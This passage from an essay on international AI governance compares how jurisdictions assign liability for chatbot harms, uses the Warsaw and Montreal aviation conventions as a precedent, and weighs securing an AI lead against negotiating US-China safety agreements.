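A treaty on liability would have to settle questions on which jurisdictions already differ. A Hangzhou court treated a chatbot as a service, the EU's new Product Liability Directive treats it as a product, and a Florida court treated it as a product only for claims about its design. The EU failed to agree on common rules of proof for its 27 members before the Commission withdrew the proposed AI Liability Directive. Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes the American approach to the internet as market-driven, the European as rights-driven and the Chinese as state-driven, and expects some fragmentation in AI rules as well.

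Liability also depends on laws unrelated to AI. The American patient on the blood thinner has a $40,000 hospital bill to claim. A British patient with the same injury would normally get free treatment from the National Health Service, so a shared liability rule would cost the company far less in London than in Ohio. If the American patient won in Ohio against a Chinese provider with no assets in the United States, he would still have to persuade a Chinese court to enforce the judgment.

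States have nevertheless agreed on shared liability rules for air travel. The Warsaw Convention of 1929 presumed that airlines were at fault when passengers were injured, but capped compensation at about $8,300, partly to protect a young industry. Under the Montreal Convention of 1999, which replaced it, airlines now owe up to about $200,000 for a passenger's proven losses from an accident, even if they were not careless, and more unless they can show they were not to blame. The United States, China, the UK and the EU are all parties.

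Airlines were a simpler case because a passenger has a ticket and a plane crash is obvious, whereas the patient may never learn that the chatbot caused his bleeding. An agreement between states can also make a light duty as hard to change as a strict one, as with the Warsaw cap on airline liability, which took 70 years to replace.

### A lead first, or an agreement first?

Some people think a country should secure its lead before it negotiates. In 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage in powerful AI and then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. The payoff tables support part of this idea. A country far ahead of its rivals loses little business by testing thoroughly, so it can impose strict duties whatever those rivals do.

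Getting far ahead is difficult. Yao and colleagues cite Stanford's AI Index, which found that the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 per cent in March 2026. A country that waits for a comfortable lead may wait indefinitely, and meanwhile it has a reason to keep its safety duties light. A rival that is behind also has little reason to sign an agreement that would keep it there. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first treaty limiting nuclear missiles in 1972, when the Soviet arsenal had roughly caught up.

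Amodei has since called for an industry-wide slowdown, outside audits and international guardrails, while Trump has called AI safety concerns a hoax, according to TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* (2026).

Chatham House argues that competition between the United States and China has brought talks on global AI governance to a standstill and is preventing the formation of institutions to manage shared risks. The alert channel and the testing exchange are modest, but they suggest that "standstill" is now too strong a word. The claim still holds for enforceable limits, since neither government has offered to accept any.

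Safety talks may also help a country that wants to win the AI race. According to former American officials who spoke to Chow for *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026), the talks give Washington valuable insight into China's progress, risks and vulnerabilities. That gives governments that care only about the race a reason to attend, but also gives each side a reason to reveal as little as possible.
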